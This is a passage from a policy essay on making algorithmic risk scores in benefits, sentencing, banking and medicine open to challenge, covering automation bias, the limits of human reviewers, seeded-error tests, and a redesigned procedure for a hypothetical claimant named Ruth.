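The doctrine applies to public bodies, not to banks, and it doesn't help if the legislature itself has fixed the rule, because officials then have no discretion to fetter. Robodebt had a more basic legal problem, which was that the debts had no proper basis. A court that finds a fetter usually sends the case back for a new decision, which may have the same result. It is also hard to prove that an office didn't listen. Of the two hypothetical offices that received payslips from 50 flagged claimants, the one that went on paying only 2 of them could say that it had read every payslip and found 48 unconvincing. To prove otherwise, a claimant would need to know about the other 49 cases.

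Common-law courts sometimes go further and doubt that software can make a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a template letter saying that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, and the tax office later asked for more interest. A majority of the court held that the letter hadn't recorded a decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. One judge dissented, arguing that the law has to adapt to how agencies now work.

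The CJEU treated a calculation as a decision even though nobody at SCHUFA had thought about the applicant. In *Pintarich*, the absence of thought meant there was no decision, and a member of the public lost something he had been promised. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. That gives people something to appeal against, but it also lets the agency say an official has decided when none has seen the case.

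### Where the tests disagree

Imagine Ruth's agency works in one of three ways. In the first, its manual requires caseworkers to suspend everyone above the threshold, though they carefully check the data first. In the second, caseworkers may override the score but almost never do, even when payslips contradict it. In the third, they study every file, understand the score's weaknesses and still follow it 97% of the time because they have found nothing better to go on.

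| How the agency works | Power to depart | Actual influence | Quality of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual forbids departures, but caseworkers check the data | Fails | The score is decisive | Fails, since the reviewer can't change the result |
| Caseworkers may depart but ignore contrary evidence | Passes on paper | The score is decisive | Fails |
| Caseworkers study each file and usually agree | Passes | The score may look decisive from the refusal rate alone | Passes |

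A test of formal power alone is easy to apply, because a court can read the manual, but it misses the second arrangement. The fettering doctrine can catch that arrangement if the claimant proves that the office never listens. A test of influence also catches it, but may catch the third arrangement too, where the caseworkers have done their job well. A test of review quality separates the two, but it requires evidence of what reviewers do with each file, and the agency controls most of that evidence.

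The best test probably depends on the consequence of meeting it. If the only consequence is that Ruth gets an explanation, a test of influence seems right, even if it sometimes covers agencies with conscientious staff. Those agencies lose little by explaining a score they nearly always follow, and Ruth needs the explanation however careful her caseworker was. If the consequence is that the agency may not use the score at all, it should get a chance to show that its caseworkers can and do reach different results. It could do this by producing the files in which claimants contradicted the score, which Ruth would also need but can't get.

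## Which arrangements keep a score open to challenge?

The most common remedy is a human reviewer. The institution keeps its software, but an official signs each decision, and the person affected has someone to complain to. This protects her only if the official can tell when the score is wrong.

### What a reviewer can catch

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that most officials can oversee algorithms well. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight. All of them assume that people can do this well, but Green found much more evidence against this than for it. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were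 right three times as often as they were. In experiments, people usually chose the wrong occasions to depart from an algorithm. Explanations often didn't help, and some made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

Reviewing scores is hard partly because an agency usually buys a model to predict better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find the model's mistakes.

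Green also argues that oversight policies make flawed tools easier to adopt. An agency can promote its software as more objective than people, then answer critics by saying that people check the results. Austria's public employment service called its algorithm objective and precise, but also said it was only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators hadn't chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

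Green concludes that if officials often have to override a tool, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That seems right when the tool makes poor predictions from the evidence it has. The conclusion is less convincing for Ruth's letter from the bakery, because no model includes every fact that might turn up, and a caseworker can use the letter without being good at spotting statistical errors. Green himself cites the study of hotline workers who were less likely to follow scores that a glitch had made wrong.

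Green would instead make institutions justify a tool before anyone uses it. The agency first has to rule out uses that would be wrong however accurate the tool was, and then consider in writing how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs little judgement and the tool is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless tests show that the tool improves their decisions. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because it is quick, and then the officials who would use the tool. The agency has to publish its case for the tool, and can't use the tool until the public has reviewed and approved that case.

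Under Green's proposal, Ruth's agency would have to justify each use of its score separately, because stopping somebody's rent money needs much more judgement than choosing files to check. A similar rule in Australia would have made Robodebt's designers explain in public how a yearly income could show what somebody earned in one fortnight. But by Green's own standard, his proposal needs testing too, since an agency can write a flattering report about its own software and the public may not have the time or knowledge to see through it.

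### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination, which is one of the main things legislators expect of them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with facts such as education and income, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

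Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed. Some professionals got no recommendations, some got recommendations from a fair model, and some got them from a generic model. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

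Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded that applicant two steps above the other. But the recommendations still changed the results. Professionals without software tended to favour women, those with the fair model showed no preference, and those with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, favoured men. The generic model also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

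Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from software, rather than automation bias. The professionals went against even strong recommendations almost half the time, but their overrides partly followed their own preferences and didn't cancel out the model's. Someone who only counted overrides would have judged them admirably independent and missed this. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

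The professionals earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and most would have earned more by always following the model. Some of those who followed the generic model may therefore have noticed the bias and accepted it for the money. Real employers face the same temptation. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for feedback on how their choices turned out and guidance on when to override the model, which a law that only requires a human reviewer doesn't provide.

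### Making a number advisory

An institution can also declare that its number is only advice. US federal courts have treated the sentencing guidelines this way for two decades. Judges use the guidelines to look up a range of prison terms based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history. Like a risk score, the range comes from applying somebody else's formula to a particular person, though it isn't a prediction. Judges originally had to sentence within the range unless an exception applied. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were using facts that no jury had found to raise the sentences defendants could receive. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory.

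Judges stayed within the range less often after *Booker* than before it. A single "before" rate would be misleading, because Congress had restricted lenient departures in the PROTECT Act of April 2003, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission analyses the years on either side of that law separately. The rates since *Booker* are:

| Period | Sentences within the guideline range |
|---|---|
| January 2005 to early December 2007 | 61.3% |
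| December 2007 to September 2008 | 59.2% |
| Fiscal year 2016 | 48.6% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 51.4% |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 41.9% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 51.5% |

The first two figures come from U.S. Sentencing Commission data on about 266,000 cases. One is from before and the other from after two further Supreme Court decisions, *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, which confirmed how free judges were to depart. The later figures come from the Commission's yearly statistics. Comparisons over such a long time are rough, partly because in 2018 the Commission changed how it presents the data. The overall rate can also change with the mix of cases, even if no judge sentences differently. If judges stay within the range in 70% of immigration cases and 40% of others, the rate rises from 49% to 55% when immigration cases go from 30% to 50% of the total.

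Some sentences fall outside the range for reasons other than a judge's rejection of it. In 2025, about 8% of sentences were below the range because the defendant had helped prosecutors. About 31% were variances, which judges justify by considerations outside the guidelines manual.

Judges still choose a sentence within the guideline range in about half of cases, and some of them would have chosen it anyway. But all judges start from the range, which Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. A judge who starts at 60 months and adjusts downwards may settle on a longer sentence than one who first asks what the crime deserves.

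Polish job-centre clerks also had an advisory score, and they departed from it less than 1% of the time. Since both systems were advisory, that label can't explain why federal judges depart more often. The judges have jobs for life and hear lawyers on both sides argue about the range, while the clerks had little time and worried about their supervisors. Calling a score advisory will therefore probably have little effect unless the institution also changes the conditions in which officials work.

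Discretion has also had a downside. *The Influence of the Guidelines on Federal Sentencing* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2020) reports that demographic differences in sentencing grew in the seven years after *Booker* and persisted for the next five. They include longer average sentences for Black men than for similar white men. Differences between court districts grew too. The guidelines were supposed to reduce both kinds of difference. The Commission can compare only people who look similar in its records, so some of the gap may reflect facts that it doesn't have.

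### Deciding before seeing the score

A caseworker can avoid starting from the score if she judges the file first. The software hides the score until she records a provisional decision and the main evidence for it. She then sees the score and can change her decision if she explains why.

Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested the order directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, where participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Incorrect advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards. This is good support for requiring a preliminary decision, though the simulation did not reproduce the pressure of a heavy caseload.

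Recording a caseworker's decisions both before and after she sees the score also lets the agency measure what the score contributes. Suppose her provisional decisions are right in 70 of 100 files and her final ones in 78. Her records might show that the score led her to correct 12 mistakes but also to change 4 correct decisions to wrong ones. The agency could then review those 4 files to find out what misled her. If it recorded only her final decisions, it would know that 78 were right but not how the score had affected them.

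Asking officials to record a decision before they see the score can fail. A caseworker in a hurry can enter "suspend" for everyone, knowing she can change it later. If the agency sends her only high-scoring files, she knows roughly what the score is before she opens them. Mixing in other files, as the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does, helps with this. The DWP also hides the risk rating completely, which makes sense when the rating is used only to choose which files to check. If the score contains information that the official can't get from the file, showing it after she records her decision wastes less of that information than hiding it.

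### Reasons for agreeing as well as departing

An official who has to explain her decision only when she disagrees with the score can save time by agreeing with it, so the agency should ask for a written reason either way. Ruth can then challenge that reason, whatever her caseworker decides.

The reason has to refer to evidence in the file. "High risk score" would be useless, because it only repeats the recommendation. If the reason is "The employer's record shows £412 for the first week of March and the claimant reported £290", Ruth can check it against her payslip. If the caseworker can't write a sentence like that, she knows she has nothing against Ruth except the score.

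If each reason takes two minutes to write, 500 files will take about 17 more hours. Caseworkers will be tempted to paste in stock phrases, so a supervisor should compare a random sample of the reasons with the files. If the supervisor read only the reasons for departing from the score, caseworkers would again feel pressure to agree with it.

Green lists written justifications and supervisors' approval for overrides among the practices that researchers should evaluate. The argument for asking staff to give reasons whether they follow a score or override it is also about incentives, and a trial would be a good way to test it. An agency could randomly assign some teams to explain only overrides and others to explain every decision, then compare how often they catch known errors.

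### Somebody else sets the threshold

The people who build a model can leave others to decide what happens at each score. With the Public Safety Assessment, the developers supply the scoring formula and each local court system writes its own decision framework linking scores to conditions of release, so two counties can use the same formula and respond differently to a score of 4. As Raji and colleagues point out, an institution also chooses how many risk levels officials see and what they can do in response, such as releasing, supervising or detaining a defendant.

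Ruth's agency could give this job to a board that includes a claimants' representative, a caseworker and somebody responsible for the budget. The modellers would tell the board how many people a threshold would flag and how many of those the agency would have paid correctly. The board would decide how serious the errors were and publish its minutes. If the vendor retrained the model, the agency would stop using the old threshold until the board had seen the new figures.

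Separating the prediction from the choice of threshold makes it clear whom to blame for a harsh threshold. It doesn't guarantee a good threshold, since a busy local board may copy the vendor's example. The argument for separation is that predicting an outcome is different from deciding how much it matters. Local frameworks are widely used, but that isn't evidence that they lead to better decisions.

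### Effective challenge in banks

A board can reject a threshold but usually can't tell whether the model itself is sound. US bank regulators have long recommended that banks have models checked by people who didn't build them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes, from development through monitoring. These experts need enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made.

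Each condition rules out a familiar kind of review. A caseworker has no expertise in statistics. A vendor that validates its own product isn't independent. An internal auditor may have expertise and independence but still write reports that nobody acts on. In Ruth's agency, effective challenge would mean that someone outside the modelling team could discover that the model is inaccurate for people with irregular hours, and could stop its use until the team fixed it.

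The regulators also recommend comparing outputs with real outcomes, validating vendors' products, and taking extra care when a bank extends a model to a new purpose. They warn that even an accurate model is risky if somebody misuses it.

The guidance leaves gaps that an agency shouldn't copy. The regulators define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so a wrongly refused borrower may get little attention if refusing her costs the bank nothing. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rules from their definition of a model, so the step that did the damage in Robodebt, dividing a year's income by 26, would escape review. A challenge team in a benefits agency should therefore examine the decision rule as well as the model. The Federal Reserve also leaves out generative AI and AI agents for now, expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets,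 and says that ignoring it won't by itself lead to supervisory criticism. The advice draws on 15 years of supervisory experience, which has some value, but not on a comparison of banks that followed it with similar banks that didn't.

### A basis that a doctor can check

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption applies only if the developer intends the software to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient. Software that fails this condition remains subject to oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

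The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026, replacing the 6 January version) explains how a developer can meet the condition. It recommends that developers tell professionals which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it was developed from and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected values. A doctor who sees that a risk estimate was made without a recent blood test can order one.

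The FDA thinks that explaining a prediction isn't enough if the doctor has no time to use the explanation. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from ordinary facts such as weight and blood pressure could be exempt from device rules, but software that predicts such an event within 24 hours could not. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse under time pressure because people can't properly consider other information. By this reasoning, a benefits caseworker with three minutes per file isn't an independent reviewer, however well the agency has documented its model.

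The 2026 revision is more permissive in other respects. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comment on the 6 January version, explains that software previously had to offer more than one option. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The agency also no longer strictly rules out risk scores. Cooley criticises it for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article on aviation. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but there is much more evidence for automation bias than the FDA cites.

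There is less evidence that the remedy works. The condition concerns what the software enables professionals to do, and the FDA asks for tests with users only in some cases. The experiments Green cites suggest that a well-explained recommendation may simply be more persuasive. A better test would give doctors recommendations with known errors, some with the explanation and some without, and compare how many errors they caught in each case.

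### What Ruth needs

These arrangements all depend on people inside the institution. Ruth knows things they don't, but she can use that knowledge only if the agency tells her what it believes and gives her time to answer.

A person who wants to challenge a score first needs notice that it affected her case. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that, under the UK information regulator's draft guidance for employers that screen job applicants automatically, general information or a link to another company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough. Employers should tell applicants how they use automation and how to challenge a decision or ask for human review. They should also check for bias every month, which protects applicants who never complain.

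Telling Ruth only that she is "high risk" wouldn't help her much, because all she could do in reply is try to prove that she is honest. If the letter showed her employer's figure for March beside her own, she could reply that the employer had reported two months' wages together. The agency should send her the records it would rely on if she disputed the claim, and explain which facts raised her score so that she can correct any errors.

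The agency should also have to prove the overpayment. When it treated silence as proof, 200 people it had paid correctly lost their money because they didn't answer a letter. If it has to prove its claim, it must ask the employer, and when the employer doesn't reply either, it must drop the claim. Suppose this happens with 30 of the 150 people it has overpaid. The agency gives up those 30 debts and takes nothing from the 200 it paid correctly. A legislature might prefer a different balance when documents are easy to find and the sums are large, but it should choose that balance openly. Green similarly criticizes laws that offer human review only on request, because they put the work on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask.

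An appeal should go to somebody who hasn't seen the score, who decides from the payslips, the employer's record and Ruth's explanation whether the agency has overpaid her. The score adds nothing important to good evidence and shouldn't make up for poor evidence. The same reasoning supports deciding before seeing the score, but the experiments on that involved first decisions, not appeals. Hiding the score also works only for disputes about facts. If Ruth objects that the model counts irregular hours against her, somebody has to look at the score and the model. The agency should send that complaint to its challenge team and apply the answer to everyone in her position, to avoid repeating Robodebt's mistake of correcting one debt at a time.

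Finally, old scores should expire. Ruth's 0.30 is an estimate from the information the agency had on one day. Suppose a caseworker then checks her file and finds nothing wrong, and these checks detect 90% of overpayments. Of 100 people like Ruth, 30 have an overpayment, and the check misses 3 of them. The other 70 have none, so 73 people have a clean check. Ruth's chance of having an overpayment is now 3 in 73, or about 4%. If the agency leaves "0.30" on her record, the next official who relies on it will overestimate her risk by a factor of about seven.

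If the score expired after, say, three months, the agency would have to calculate a new one or go without. The new calculation has to use the result of the check, or it will return the same 0.30. The agency can keep the old score in an archive that caseworkers can't open, rather than delete it, because Ruth may need it to challenge a past decision and researchers may need it to test the model.

### Reading override and reversal rates

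An institution with all these safeguards still needs to know whether they work. Overrides are the easiest thing to count, but their rate alone doesn't show whether caseworkers are catching the model's mistakes. Two offices might each override 2 of every 100 recommendations, though caseworkers in the first caught the only two mistakes the model made, while those in the second have stopped checking and the model made 30.

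Some regulators treat officials' frequent agreement with a score as a warning that the decision is in effect automated. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but a quota for overrides would be harmful. If a model is right in 97 of 100 cases and officials have to override 10, at least 7 of the overrides will be wrong. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals also shows that a high override rate can coexist with discrimination.

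Seeded errors give better evidence of whether caseworkers check the recommendations. The agency takes old files whose correct answers it knows, changes the names, and adds copies to each office's caseload, some with wrong recommendations attached. Suppose each office gets 50 files with wrong recommendations. Caseworkers in the first office reject 40 of those recommendations, and caseworkers in the second reject 4. That is strong evidence that the second office isn't really checking. Each office also needs test files with correct recommendations, because caseworkers who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

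A test of 50 files is fairly crude. An office that caught 40 could plausibly have a long-run rate from about 69% to 91%. Staff may also recognise the tests and work more carefully on them, and the planted errors may be easier to see than real ones. The agency must ensure that no test affects anybody's money. It should use the results to improve working conditions before it disciplines anyone, because the second office's caseworkers may not be the problem if they have half as much time per file.

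The Joint Research Centre deliberately ran the kind of test that the hotline glitch created by accident. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight mandatory. It describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. That is a reason to test reviewers repeatedly instead of assuming that they will improve with practice.

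Reversals on appeal need a different check, a random review of the cases nobody appealed. Suppose the agency suspends 500 people, 40 appeal, and 30 of them win. It could truthfully report that 75% of appeals succeed, or that appeals overturn 6% of all suspensions. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has examined the other 460 suspensions. If the agency reviews a random 60 of those and finds 24 mistakes, it can estimate about 184 mistakes among the 460. Adding the 30 successful appeals gives about 214 wrong suspensions, or 43%. A low reversal rate can also mean that the appeal body trusts the score as much as the caseworkers do, so the agency needs to test that body with seeded errors as well.

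### A new procedure for the benefits agency

Ruth's agency can now rebuild its process so that it uses the score only to choose which files to check. A public board approves that use and the size of the top band. The agency puts the 500 files in that band into a queue with 200 picked at random from the rest. Caseworkers see neither the score nor the reason a file is in the queue, so its presence there is little evidence of an error. They check each file and record their findings with evidence, whether or not they find an error.

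The agency cannot suspend Ruth's payments because of her score alone. If a caseworker finds a mismatch in her wages, the agency sends her both figures and asks her employer to confirm them, and her payments continue in the meantime. The agency demands repayment only if it can show what she earned and what she reported, and she can appeal to somebody who sees that evidence without the score. If the check finds no problem, its result replaces the old score.

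The table estimates staff time for one round, assuming that checks find every overpayment and raise no false alarms. Only the figure of 7.5 minutes per check comes from a real agency.

| Step | Work | Hours | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the top band without seeing the score | 500 files at 7.5 minutes | 62.5 | Experiments on judging before seeing advice |
| Check random files | 200 files at 7.5 minutes | 25 | Standard sampling, which shows what the model misses |
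| Record a reason for every result | 700 reasons at 2 minutes | 23 | Argued for |
| Have a second caseworker check some files | 70 files at 7.5 minutes | 9 | Argued for |
| Add test files with known answers | 50 files at 9.5 minutes | 8 | Similar tests in experiments |
| Send claimants the evidence and consider replies | 168 cases at 30 minutes | 84 | Argued for; Michigan shows the harm of poor notice |
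| Hear appeals without the score | 20 appeals at 2 hours | 40 | Argued for |

The total is about 250 hours of staff time, four times as much as checking the top band and doing nothing else. Automatic suspension would take almost no staff time, but it would stop the payments of 350 people who had done nothing wrong. Protecting each of them takes about 43 minutes. The board and the challenge team would add to that total, although the agency could share them with other agencies that use similar models.

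Waiting also costs money. If the 168 overpaid claimants each get £80 too much a month, an extra month of letters and replies adds £13,440 in overpayments, some of which the agency will never recover. The agency could shorten the wait by asking employers for records electronically, or make an exception where there is strong evidence of a large fraud in progress.

Caseworkers will sometimes read the same payslips differently, which makes decisions less consistent. The second checks show how often this happens. If two caseworkers disagree about 7 of the 70 files, the agency can look for a pattern, such as confusion about how to count holiday pay, and write a rule for it. Such a rule, which Ruth can read, makes decisions more consistent without making anyone follow the score.

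The agency should test the steps that lack evidence by introducing them first in randomly chosen offices. After a year, it could compare how many planted errors each group of offices caught, how many correct payments each group wrongly disputed, and how long claimants waited. If writing reasons for agreement took 23 hours and caught no errors, the agency could use those hours to check more files.
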